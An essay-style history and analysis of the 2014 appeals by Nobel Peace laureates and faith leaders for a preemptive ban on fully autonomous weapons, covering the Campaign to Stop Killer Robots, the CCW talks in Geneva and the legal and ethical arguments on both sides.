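# The 2014 calls by Nobel Peace laureates and faith leaders for a ban on killer robots

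## The campaign against autonomous weapons before May 2014

In 2014 two groups with moral standing, but no military or technical role, asked governments to ban weapons that would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners issued a joint statement on 12 May, the day before states opened their first multilateral talks on such weapons in Geneva. In November religious leaders and faith-based organisations followed with an interfaith declaration, which the Dutch peace group PAX had organised with Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement. Both groups joined a campaign that had gone public only in April 2013, and they used largely the same arguments.

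### The weapon

Campaigners called the weapons they wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Christof Heyns (2013), the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, gave the usual definition in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*: weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The US Department of Defense accepted that definition, as did Human Rights Watch, the organisation that did most to start the push for a ban, and people at this stage disagreed more about policy than about meaning.

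The drones of 2014 did not count as autonomous weapons, because a person at a distant screen decided when to fire. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that an autonomous weapon's on-board computers would decide who should be targeted, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

Supervised autonomy lies between the two, with a human "on the loop" who watches the machine and can override it. Heyns doubted that the override would give the human much control. A robot may process its inputs in nanoseconds, and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a given shot, in which case the human is in effect out of the loop. The boundaries between these categories were unclear even to people who used them regularly. Human Rights Watch (2014) described a Samsung sentry robot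 in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, whose sensors detected movement and alerted soldiers, who then decided whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch called that setting "on-the-loop", though it sounds closer to "in the loop" by Heyns's definitions, since a person had to decide before the robot fired.

No state was known to have fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The United States and Britain had prototype combat aircraft, the X-47B and the Taranis, which campaigners saw as signs of where armies were heading. They therefore wanted states to agree to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them.

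### The legal vocabulary

Campaigners argued that a machine would lack the judgement to follow two rules of the law of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets, which means telling a fighter from a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, so someone must weigh two things that have no common unit. Campaigners also warned of an "accountability gap", because it was unclear whether the law could hold the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer responsible if a robot killed unlawfully.

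The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers their case. If public conscience has legal weight, a campaign could cite the opinions of laureates and clergy as evidence of it, though lawyers dispute how far the clause reaches.

"Meaningful human control" is the newest and least settled of these terms. It expresses the idea that a person must exercise real judgement over each use of force, but by 2014 nobody had agreed on how much judgement was required or at what moment. The US government preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement", which could allow for little human judgement.

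### From "Losing Humanity" to the scientists' call

Engineers, philosophers and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009, and a British group called Article 36 asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012. On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they launched publicly six months later.

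On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report arguing for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) said that the weapons would lack the human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians. It also argued that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations.

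Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive that barred the development and fielding of fully autonomous lethal weapons unless officials followed special approval procedures. Human Rights Watch (2013) described it as in effect the world's first moratorium on such weapons. But senior officials could waive the policy, and Human Rights Watch doubted that American restraint would last if other countries began to deploy them.

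The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. In its launch release, it called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Besides raising legal objections, it warned that the weapons could lead to a robotic arms race and make governments more willing to go to war because fewer of their soldiers would be at risk. Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line".

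Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May, and he was more cautious than the Campaign. He asked states to adopt national moratoria, rather than a ban, on everything from testing to use until they had agreed an international framework, and he wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. Contrary to the Campaign's launch release, he thought autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially if they worked alongside human soldiers. He also noted that some specialists believed the technology, within proper bounds, could make war more humane, so that rejecting it outright might itself be a failure to protect life.

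Heyns's deepest objection would apply even if the machines obeyed the law and, on average, saved lives. He held that one would still have to ask whether it is wrong in itself to let machines decide whom to kill, and that if it is, no degree of technical competence could make up for it. He argued that a human being should make the decision and take responsibility for each death, whereas machines "lack morality and mortality". This objection applies to the killing of enemy soldiers as much as civilians, unlike the objection about distinction.

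Twenty states responded in the debate that day. Britain said that existing rules were sufficient and that it did not support an international ban, according to the British UN association UNA-UK. Britain was also one of six states, with the United States, France, Brazil, Pakistan and Switzerland, that wanted the matter to go to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This was broadly consistent with its opposition to a ban, since any member of the CCW can block one.

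In October, ICRAC collected the signatures of 272 computing experts in 37 countries for a call to prohibit the weapons. *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and James Hendler, a former member of the US Air Force's science advisory board. The full text, posted on ICRAC's website in *The Scientists' Call* (Sauer, 2012), makes two sorts of claim. The first is empirical. The experts found no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons had, or would have in the foreseeable future, the ability to identify targets accurately, understand a situation or use force proportionately. They also worried that the algorithms of rival armies might interact unstably and start or escalate a conflict. Better engineering could in time answer at least the objection about targets. The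 second claim would hold however much the technology improved: "Decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines." The signatories' expertise gave them special standing on the first claim, but no more authority than a bishop has on the second.

### Four days of talks

The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty whose main convention holds only general provisions. The prohibitions are in five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. Any member may propose another protocol, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore have become a sixth protocol if the members had agreed.

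Agreement is hard to reach because the members decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of any formal objection. This is a weaker condition than unanimity, and they point out that a state may let a text through while disliking parts of it. But a single objection is enough to block a proposal, which is why critics call the rule a veto for everybody.

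The convention's members may never have properly adopted the consensus rule. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the practice to 1980, when delegates approved the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. UN lawyers said in 1995 that this did not bind the members, who were free to choose another procedure. They have still kept consensus, even for procedural matters. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the members had to continue informally.

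The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up killer robots in November 2013. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who chaired that year's meeting, proposed a draft mandate on 11 November for three days of informal talks. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) records the negotiations, which extended the talks to four days. India asked for and obtained a reference to the "objectives and purposes" of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the words "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, without success. The dispute had some substance, because "emerging" directed the talks towards future weapons rather than those armies already owned.

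The members adopted the mandate on 15 November. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) reproduces the text, under which experts were to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" at an informal meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014. The chair would then write a report "under his own responsibility", so no state had to endorse it. The mandate did not commit the members to negotiations or to a second meeting, which would require a new consensus the following November.

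All 117 members could agree to the mandate probably because governments opposed to a ban seem to have given up little by doing so. Still, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, had reason to be pleased. A single objection would have blocked the mandate, but no state objected. The agreement came less than six months after states first debated the subject in any UN forum, and 44 states had spoken on it publicly by the end of the year.

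### Lasers and landmines

Campaigners had two precedents to cite, and the two suggest different strategies.

In 1995 the members of the CCW, the forum that was now discussing autonomous weapons, adopted by consensus a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such a weapon, so the ban was preemptive. Human Rights Watch had led the campaign for it. But the protocol prohibits only use and transfer, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wanted to stop development and production. A blinding laser is also a fairly distinct object, defined by its purpose. Heyns warned that autonomous weapons combine many technologies, often with several uses each, which may make them harder to restrict, and he noted that some experts would regulate intent or use instead of the hardware.

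Antipersonnel landmines were banned outside the CCW. Armies had laid them for decades, and the CCW's protocol on mines restricted them without banning them. A full ban there required consensus, which some members' opposition made impossible, so governments that wanted one negotiated it elsewhere. Led by Canada and working with non-governmental organisations, they produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 through what became known as the Ottawa Process. A similar group did the same for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. By Rosert's count, the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 member states in January 2021 and the laser protocol had 109, so a treaty made outside the CCW need not be marginal. However, such a treaty binds only the states that join, and those with the most use for a weapon can stay out. That was the case for trying the CCW first. Human Rights Watch noted that its members included all five permanent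 members of the UN Security Council, along with countries such as Israel and South Korea that were working on autonomous weapons.

Several people who sought a ban on autonomous weapons had earlier campaigned against landmines or cluster bombs. Williams had shared her Nobel Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines for work that led to the 1997 treaty. In April 2011, before the Campaign existed, she published an article urging a ban on what she called "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the joint landmine and cluster munition coalition, Wareham had worked on both treaties, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the campaign against cluster bombs. They knew how to run a coalition, and knew from experience that states could agree to a ban outside the CCW if talks there failed.

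At the London launch, Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada argued that the world had waited for a crisis before acting on landmines and should not wait this time. He did not mention that acting early left campaigners against killer robots in 2013 with only a forecast of harm, whereas campaigners against landmines could point to people whom mines had already maimed. Heyns recognized that little may be known about a weapon's risks before anyone builds it, but that once it exists, the interests behind it may be too strong to control. He thought it was better to act before the weapon existed, despite the uncertainty.

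### The Campaign in May 2014

Wareham (2013), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, told the CCW's members in November that the coalition had 44 organisations in 22 countries. Just before the Geneva talks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) put the coalition at 51 organisations in two dozen countries and announced a delegation of 40 people.

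A steering committee of nine organisations ran the Campaign. Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator and ICRAC the scientists. Article 36, Mines Action Canada and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan brought experience from earlier weapons campaigns, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom brought a long history of disarmament work at the UN. The other three organisations mattered most to the 2014 appeals. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams and five other women laureates had founded in 2006, gave the Campaign direct access to winners of the Peace Prize. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs had long brought scientists into the effort to abolish nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. PAX, until recently called IKV Pax Christi, had published a report on drones and robots in warfare in May 2011 and later organised the religious leaders.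 The organisers of the 2014 moral appeals were therefore part of the Campaign's leadership, and governments had no reason to see the appeals as the judgement of disinterested outsiders.

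## The Nobel Peace laureates' statement of May 2014

Jody Williams released the laureates' ten-paragraph statement on 12 May 2014. It carries the names of 14 people and six organisations that had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams chaired, announced it in *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (2014). Human Rights Watch published a report on killer robots and human rights law the same day, and campaigners briefed 20 UN correspondents in Geneva. According to Wareham, this began a week of heavy press coverage.

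### The text

The laureates began by praising the Campaign and said they "whole-heartedly" embraced its goal of a preemptive ban. They called it "unconscionable" that people were expanding research on machines able to kill without human intervention. They gave no argument for this, their strongest moral claim, although Heyns's objection to machines deciding whom to kill would have supported it. The full text, in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, cites Heyns only to support the legal objections and a point about compassion, and it omits that he had asked for a moratorium rather than a ban.

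The laureates wrote that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years and that others expected them sooner, but they named none of these experts. They also wrote, without giving a source, that over 70 countries had drones and that many of them wanted to create robots that would "kill human beings on their own". The claim that many countries wanted such robots looks overstated. That day's release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named only six countries that were using robotic systems with some degree of autonomy and lethality, and during the talks no government said openly that it was developing fully autonomous weapons.

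The laureates acknowledged that supporters of killer robots had "many arguments": robots put no soldiers at risk, they do not tire or get scared, emotion does not cloud their decisions, and they may cost less than crewed weapons at a time of shrinking budgets. Later in the statement, they called saving soldiers' lives "a key argument". But they never mentioned the argument that campaigners find hardest to answer, that robots might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

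The laureates borrowed most of their replies and acknowledged doing so. They took from "Losing Humanity" the claims that robots would struggle to meet the law's tests of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and that a machine has no compassion to restrain it from killing civilians. They asked who should answer for an unlawful killing and asserted that the obstacles to holding anyone accountable were "huge". They also asserted that lethal robots would "likely spawn a new arms race", without explaining how.

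The laureates' best reply was that leaving the killing to machines might make it easier to go to war and shift the burden of war onto civilians. They presented this as something "many fear", but the reasoning is easy to supply. A government that expects few of its own soldiers to die has one less reason to avoid war, and the people living where the robots fight are in as much danger as before.

The laureates had a fair reason for speaking outside their expertise. They wrote that the debate had until then taken place almost entirely among scientists, ethicists, lawyers and the military, with virtually no public discussion of whether such weapons were moral. Unfortunately, their own statement said little about that question.

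### Who signed

Four of the 14 individual signatories had been presidents: Lech Walesa of Poland, Oscar Arias Sánchez of Costa Rica, F.W. de Klerk of South Africa and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who had fought the apartheid system that de Klerk's party built, also signed. The other men were Adolfo Pérez Esquivel, John Hume and Muhammad Yunus. The women were Williams, Mairead Maguire, Rigoberta Menchú Tum, Shirin Ebadi, Leymah Gbowee and Tawakkol Karman.

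All six women belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative, which sat on the Campaign's steering committee with Pugwash, one of the six organisations that signed. Pugwash's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief, signed for it, then joined the Campaign's delegation in Geneva and spoke beside Williams at a Campaign event there, according to Pugwash's *Geneva killer robot side event* (2014). Amnesty International, which also signed, had people in that delegation too. The other four organisations were the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), the International Peace Bureau, and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

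At least eight of the 20 signatories already belonged to the Campaign, the coalition they were applauding, so the statement was partly a self-endorsement. It would have been better evidence of independent opinion if all the signatories had been people like Walesa and de Klerk, who were clearly not professional disarmament campaigners.

In June, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) put the number of laureates at "more than 20" and named Betty Williams, who had shared the 1976 prize with Maguire. She is not on the list of 12 May but may have added her name afterwards, which would bring the total to 21. The Campaign also described the laureates as opposing weapons that attack "without meaningful human control", a phrase they had not used.

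Several of the best-known living laureates are missing from the list, including Barack Obama, Jimmy Carter, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Dalai Lama, Aung San Suu Kyi and Kofi Annan. The list does not show whether they declined or were never invited, so their absence is poor evidence of opposition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has won the prize three times, did not sign either, but by October 2025 it wanted a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, as it set out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025).

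### The talks of 13 to 16 May

Representatives of 87 states (86 elsewhere in Wareham's account) came to Geneva, a record for this kind of CCW meeting. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, opened the meeting by urging delegates to take "bold action" before the weapons existed, as they had with blinding lasers. He also praised the Campaign and singled out Dhanapala and Williams for their leadership (Møller 2014, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*). Williams then delivered the laureates' statement in her own remarks.

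Five states asked for a ban. Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See did so on the first day, and Cuba on the last. Ecuador wanted a new protocol against the design and use of the weapons. Egypt argued that experience shows it is better to ban a weapon before it is deployed than after. Pakistan, which also wanted a protocol, warned of "one-sided killing" and said that states facing such weapons might respond with nuclear ones. The Holy See worried that they would make war too easy, much as the laureates did. There is little sign that the statement influenced any of the five. In Wareham's brief summaries of what governments said, many thank civil society and none cites the laureates.

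No state argued vigorously for the weapons. The Czech Republic and Israel came closest, and Israel argued that robots might comply with the law better than people because they would be more predictable and have no emotions. American officials called talk of a ban "premature". Stephen Townley, who led the US delegation, complained that people were still picturing a humanoid machine choosing its targets in a busy city, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. The Americans also objected to the idea that a weapon decides anything, saying that it matches what its sensors detect against criteria that people have set.

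Austria proposed freezing existing programmes. Boulanin and Grip record in *Humanitarian arms control* that France opposed a moratorium because the same technology has civilian uses, and that Spain thought it premature until states had defined what it would cover.

Most of the states that spoke agreed that "meaningful human control" was important. This was progress for the Campaign, but it also let governments sound concerned without supporting a ban. Pakistan saw this danger and said it would not accept the phrase as a substitute for a ban. The United States and India were reluctant to endorse even the phrase. Britain, which had opposed a ban a year earlier, committed to meaningful human control over all its weapons.

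### Could robots spare civilians?

Two roboticists who had been arguing with each other for years spoke at the meeting on the first afternoon. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought that robots might one day behave better in war than soldiers. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired ICRAC, thought this was a "dream".

Arkin had set out his case the year before in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, which the US Army Research Office helped to fund. He begins by arguing that soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge and frustration, or because they are young, badly trained or under unclear orders, and that more than a century of humanitarian law has not stopped them. He told the meeting that being human is "the weakest point in the kill chain".

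Arkin's most interesting reason for hope is that robots need not protect themselves. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, whereas a commander can accept the loss of a robot that waits. Arkin adds that robots will have better sensors, can combine information from more sources than a person can, and will feel no anger. They also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. He thinks this may be why the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots serving alongside soldiers could also record and report war crimes, which might deter soldiers from committing them.

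Arkin argues that if robots killed fewer civilians, there might be a moral duty to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch had taken a similar view of precision-guided bombs in cities, and finds it inconsistent for the organisation to demand a ban on robots before anyone has done the research.

Arkin acknowledged that this was far off. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". He expected success "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow situations. In *Counterpoint*, he later gave the examples of clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He supported Heyns's call for a moratorium and wrote that he was "not averse" to a ban, but he thought a ban was premature and probably unenforceable.

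Sharkey replied that after decades of research there was still no reliable way for a machine to tell a fighter from a civilian. He thought judging proportionality would be even harder for a machine, because it relies on the judgement of an experienced commander. He also disputed the assumption that one careful country would use the weapons in limited circumstances. He argued that if the weapons worked, they would spread, and nobody could predict what would happen when rival systems met or when an enemy learned to fool them.

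The point about proliferation is the stronger of the two. Arkin had already conceded that robots could not yet distinguish targets well enough, so on that point the two men disagreed mainly about whether future robots could. But even if Arkin's laboratory succeeded completely, other armies could build the robot without the restraint.

Arkin also disagreed with the Campaign about whether autonomous weapons already existed. He defined them much as Heyns did, but concluded that they were already in service, citing the Patriot missile system and the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against incoming missiles. *Nobel Peace Prize laureates add support to ban on 'killer robots'*, a story by Canada's Global News, also gave the Phalanx as an example. If Arkin was right, a ban could not be wholly preemptive. Most delegations took the talks to be about future weapons, but the ICRC told them that there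 was "no clear line" between automated and autonomous systems.

When the chair invited questions, Williams asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. This was a good question about motives, and a reason to doubt that armies would pay for the restraint Arkin had in mind, but it does not show that he was wrong about what robots could do. A weapon can spare civilians even if its makers had other purposes, and the precision-guided bomb may be an example. Williams also answered the claim that killer robots were inevitable, saying that robots might be inevitable but that giving them decisions over life and death was not.

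The next day, Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, supported Arkin. He argued that only human beings can be inhumane and that robots would not commit rape. He also thought it reasonable to assume that computers would one day distinguish civilians from combatants. Heather Roff of ICRAC replied that rape in war is often state policy, so replacing soldiers with robots might not end it. The ICRC said that the legal speakers had relied on "many assumptions and unknowns".

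Sassòli (2014) attached heavy conditions to his support. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, he disagrees directly with Sharkey, denying that targeting requires value judgements a machine could not make. But he also requires that someone constantly update the weapon on the military advantage of each attack, because it could not judge proportionality otherwise. A robot that needs these updates is less independent than the one the laureates feared.

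The laureates' point about compassion only partly answers Arkin. He could accept that compassion sometimes saves civilians and reply that fear and anger kill more of them. Which effect is larger is a question of fact, and the laureates offered no evidence on it. Campaigners had a better answer. They argued that a remotely controlled weapon already gives some of the same benefits as an autonomous one, since its operator is in no danger and has no need to shoot first, while a person still makes the decision.

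The argument that robots would make wars easier to start is much stronger, because it could hold even if Arkin were right about every battle. If robots cut civilian deaths in each war by a third but made wars twice as common, total civilian deaths would still rise by a third. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Arkin needs some estimate of them before he can say that robots would save lives overall. He lists the objection in his paper and writes that he has answered it elsewhere. Nils Melzer, another of the legal experts in Geneva, argued that every weapon lowers the attacker's risk and that governments would not delegate the decision to go to war. His first point is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts drones, but his second doesn't address the worry that politicians themselves would choose war more readily.

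The word "unconscionable" suggests another objection: if it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, Arkin's casualty figures may not settle the matter, however good they become. The philosopher Robert Sparrow later tried to make that case in full in *Robots and respect*. He grants that the ethical argument for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have admitted, at least in restricted settings, but still concludes that it is unethical, on grounds that do not depend on the number of deaths. The laureates needed an argument of this kind, and they were well placed to make one in plain language.

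### Eighteen experts, all men

The organisers had invited 18 experts to address the meeting, and every one of them was a man. Norway and Williams both complained on the first day. Williams returned to the subject on 11 June in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, in an article with the headline "Even Killer Robots Have a Gender Gap". Several men in the Campaign, she wrote, had heard privately that "there were no suitable women to fill the slots". When campaigners protested, officials suggested that they should be pleased that at least one of the moderators was a woman. (There were two, the ambassadors of Mali and Sierra Leone.)

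The excuse was hard to believe, because women made up half of the Campaign's own delegation. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, and Roff both challenged the legal experts from the floor. Inviting women would not simply have meant inviting more campaigners, either. Mary Cummings, for example, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told the Arms Control Association that she wanted "a debate based on facts, not fear".

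All three members of the panel had argued that the weapons were not inherently illegal, and Docherty also complained that it included no lawyers with other views. The British group Article 36 responded to the all-male line-up by collecting the names of men who promised not to speak on panels without women, and more than three dozen signed within days.

### From the chair's report to December

Simon-Michel, the French chair, ended the meeting with a four-page report listing four ways forward that delegations had mentioned: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research, and a preemptive ban. *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, an editorial by the campaigner Acheson on the last day, noted that most states wanted further discussion before choosing among them. It also argued that supporters of the weapons were relying on technology that might never exist,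 while opponents drew on what people already knew about machines and human behaviour. This comparison is a little generous to the campaigners, since the arms race they feared was also a forecast.

The Campaign wanted the next round to be more formal, with a Group of Governmental Experts. In November the CCW's members agreed only to a second informal meeting, of up to five days, in April 2015. Russia doubted that even this was wise.

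In December the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, a regular gathering of prizewinners, repeated the call for a ban. Its declaration, reproduced by the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD in *Declaration of 2014 World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates pushes for disarmament* (2014), is mainly about nuclear weapons. The summit gave killer robots two sentences, supporting a preemptive ban and calling the weapons a "new form of inhumane warfare". It was far more practical about nuclear weapons, asking states to conclude a treaty within two years of starting talks and calling for negotiations "open to all states and blockable by none". It made no such demands for killer robots, even though the CCW's consensus rule lets any state block a decision.

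## The interfaith declaration of 2014

A month before that summit, PAX and Pax Christi International brought governments a second moral appeal, this one from religious leaders. Churches had asked for a ban before the laureates did. In early November 2013, World Council of Churches delegates meeting in Busan, South Korea, used their *Statement on the Way of Just Peace* to ask governments to support "a pre-emptive ban on drones and other robotic weapons systems" that select and strike targets without human intervention. The request covered drones only when "operating in fully autonomous mode", so it did not apply to the drones of the day. It was one of six requests to governments in the statement, which also addressed greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons.

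### From Busan to Geneva

The interfaith declaration is harder to date. PAX's web page asking for signatures, *Interfaith declaration* (2014), is dated 1 February 2014, but nothing else confirms that date, and it could be a placeholder from a later rebuild of the website. On 13 November the Campaign wrote, in *Substantive Talks on Killer Robots Must Continue* (2014), that PAX had released the declaration "this week".

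Both dates could be right if PAX spent nine months collecting names before the formal launch. The declaration mentions neither the Geneva talks of May 2014 nor the laureates, as one would expect if it was written by February. In an undated appeal for Canadian signatures, Mines Action Canada presented the declaration as building on the Busan request and wrote that religious groups were "beginning" to call for a ban. That also suggests an early start but doesn't prove it.

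Just before the launch, PAX (2014) announced that more than 70 religious leaders, representatives and faith-based organisations had signed. The Campaign shortened this to "more than 70 faith leaders", which left out the organisations. Pax Christi International then presented the declaration on 13 November at an event the Campaign held alongside the CCW's annual meeting in Geneva.

### The declaration's argument

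The *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* begins with a moral claim: "A decision with such grave consequences should never be made by a machine." It calls robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life". It then objects, as the laureates had, that robots will be unable to tell fighters from civilians properly, that nobody will answer for the deaths they cause, and that leaders will go to war more easily because the risk shifts away from their own soldiers.

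The religious leaders were more categorical than the laureates. The laureates called the obstacles to accountability "huge", whereas the religious leaders wrote that the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander "cannot" be legally responsible. Unlike the laureates, they listed no arguments in favour of the weapons. But they also left out the laureates' warning of an arms race and their point about compassion.

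The signatories wrongly wrote that other weapons "were only banned after their use" had shown grave humanitarian consequences. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers was preemptive, and the Campaign cited that precedent in its press release on the day of the launch. It was an odd mistake to bring to a CCW meeting, since the laser protocol was the best evidence that the members could do what the signatories wanted.

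Little in the text is specifically religious, and a secular group such as a trade union could have signed it with a few words changed. Apart from using the word "sacredness", the signatories appeal to religion mainly by recalling that religious leaders had earlier opposed landmines and cluster munitions. They mention neither God nor scripture. The delegates in Busan had affirmed that every human being bears the image of God, which could have supported a claim about dignity, although they didn't connect it to robots. PAX had good reason to leave out Christian doctrine, which a Buddhist monk could hardly have endorsed.

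The signatories' requests were fairly mild. They called on governments to take part in the international debate and to "work towards a ban" on developing, producing and using the weapons. They set no deadline and did not say where governments should negotiate.

### Would a better machine answer the objection?

The signatories assert that robotic warfare violates human dignity, but they don't explain why. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who represented the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, had given a fuller argument on the first day of the May talks. The Campaign counted the Holy See among the five states that asked for a ban that week. The text of Tomasi's speech in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) contains no explicit call for one, though he cited the laser protocol as an example of acting in time.

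Tomasi asked whether machines programmed well enough to comply with the law of war could replace people in decisions over life and death, and answered "no". He mentioned an "ethical governor", Arkin's name for software meant to keep a robot within the law, and said that technical compliance, "even if possible, is not sufficient".

Some of his reasoning concerns results. He cited studies of soldiers that suggest people are innately averse to killing, and said this aversion can lead to moments of compassion in war. A robot that made fewer errors than soldiers would weaken both this argument and the laureates' point about compassion.

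But Tomasi also thought that leaving people out of the decision was wrong in itself, and a better machine can't fix that. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who spoke the next day, offered a possible reason. According to Wareham, he argued that the laws of war rest on people recognising the humanity of those they are about to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) similarly argues that a machine can't respect the dignity of the person it kills, because it can understand neither the value of a life nor the significance of its loss.

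The objection based on dignity therefore survives, but upholding it could mean accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers fighting in a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and robots would kill five. Anyone who forbids the robots for the sake of dignity has to explain why five more people should die so that a human can make the decision. Some people will accept those deaths, as they accept that torture is wrong even when it would save lives. Neither Tomasi nor the signatories discussed this trade-off.

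Another difficulty is that soldiers already kill people they never see. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates, and its commander may know only roughly who is there. If that is compatible with the dignity of the dead, launching a robot might be too. A supporter of the ban can reply that the artillery commander at least chose the place and the moment, while the robot's commander left both open. This is a good reply, but the difference is one of degree. The reply is much stronger against a robot that hunts across a province for a week than against one that searches a single airfield for ten minutes.

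The Holy See objected to remotely controlled drones as well as autonomous weapons, which made its position consistent, though armies with drones were unlikely to accept it. In November 2013, Tomasi (2013) warned in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* that even a drone with a human in the loop might lose "the essential human component" if its operators lacked training or time to think.

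Canada suggested in May that the objection might be partly an "ugh factor", which would vary between societies and could fade as people got used to civilian robots. Germany agreed that what people find acceptable changes, but said it didn't want its society to get used to machines deciding over life and death. Germany had the stronger argument, because people can get used to bad things. A prediction that they will stop objecting is therefore no evidence that the objection is mistaken.

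José Henríquez, the secretary general of Pax Christi International, seems to have understood that the case for a ban should not depend on what robots can't do. In PAX's announcement before the launch, he said that the issue was "what we want to use technology for", whatever it might be capable of. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* raises a related worry, the possibility that a machine might sometimes discriminate as well as a human, or better. Yet the declaration has two sentences on dignity at the start, and most of its objections concern the machines' shortcomings.

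### Who answers for the robot?

The signatories first wrote that "it seems that no one can be held accountable" after a robot kills civilians, but three sentences later they made the same claim without "seems".

Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at the University of Giessen, had already disputed the claim in Geneva on 15 May. He thought responsibility was mainly a question of command and control, and the decisive moment was "the launching of the attack". A court can examine what a commander knew and intended at that moment, however the weapon works. In his view, the programmer, the commander and a civilian supervisor would not escape responsibility.

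David Akerson answered him for ICRAC (2014) the same day. He agreed that the law could hold someone responsible for the launch. But he said an autonomous weapon goes on making decisions after the last human one, in conditions that nobody can foresee even if it works as designed. He added that machines increasingly write software, so people may not have written the weapon's program.

The unpredictability that Akerson described also partly supports Marauhn's argument. If a commander launches a weapon in a crowded town knowing that nobody can predict what it will do there, that looks reckless, and a court could blame the commander for it. It would be harder to blame a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon before it killed a family.

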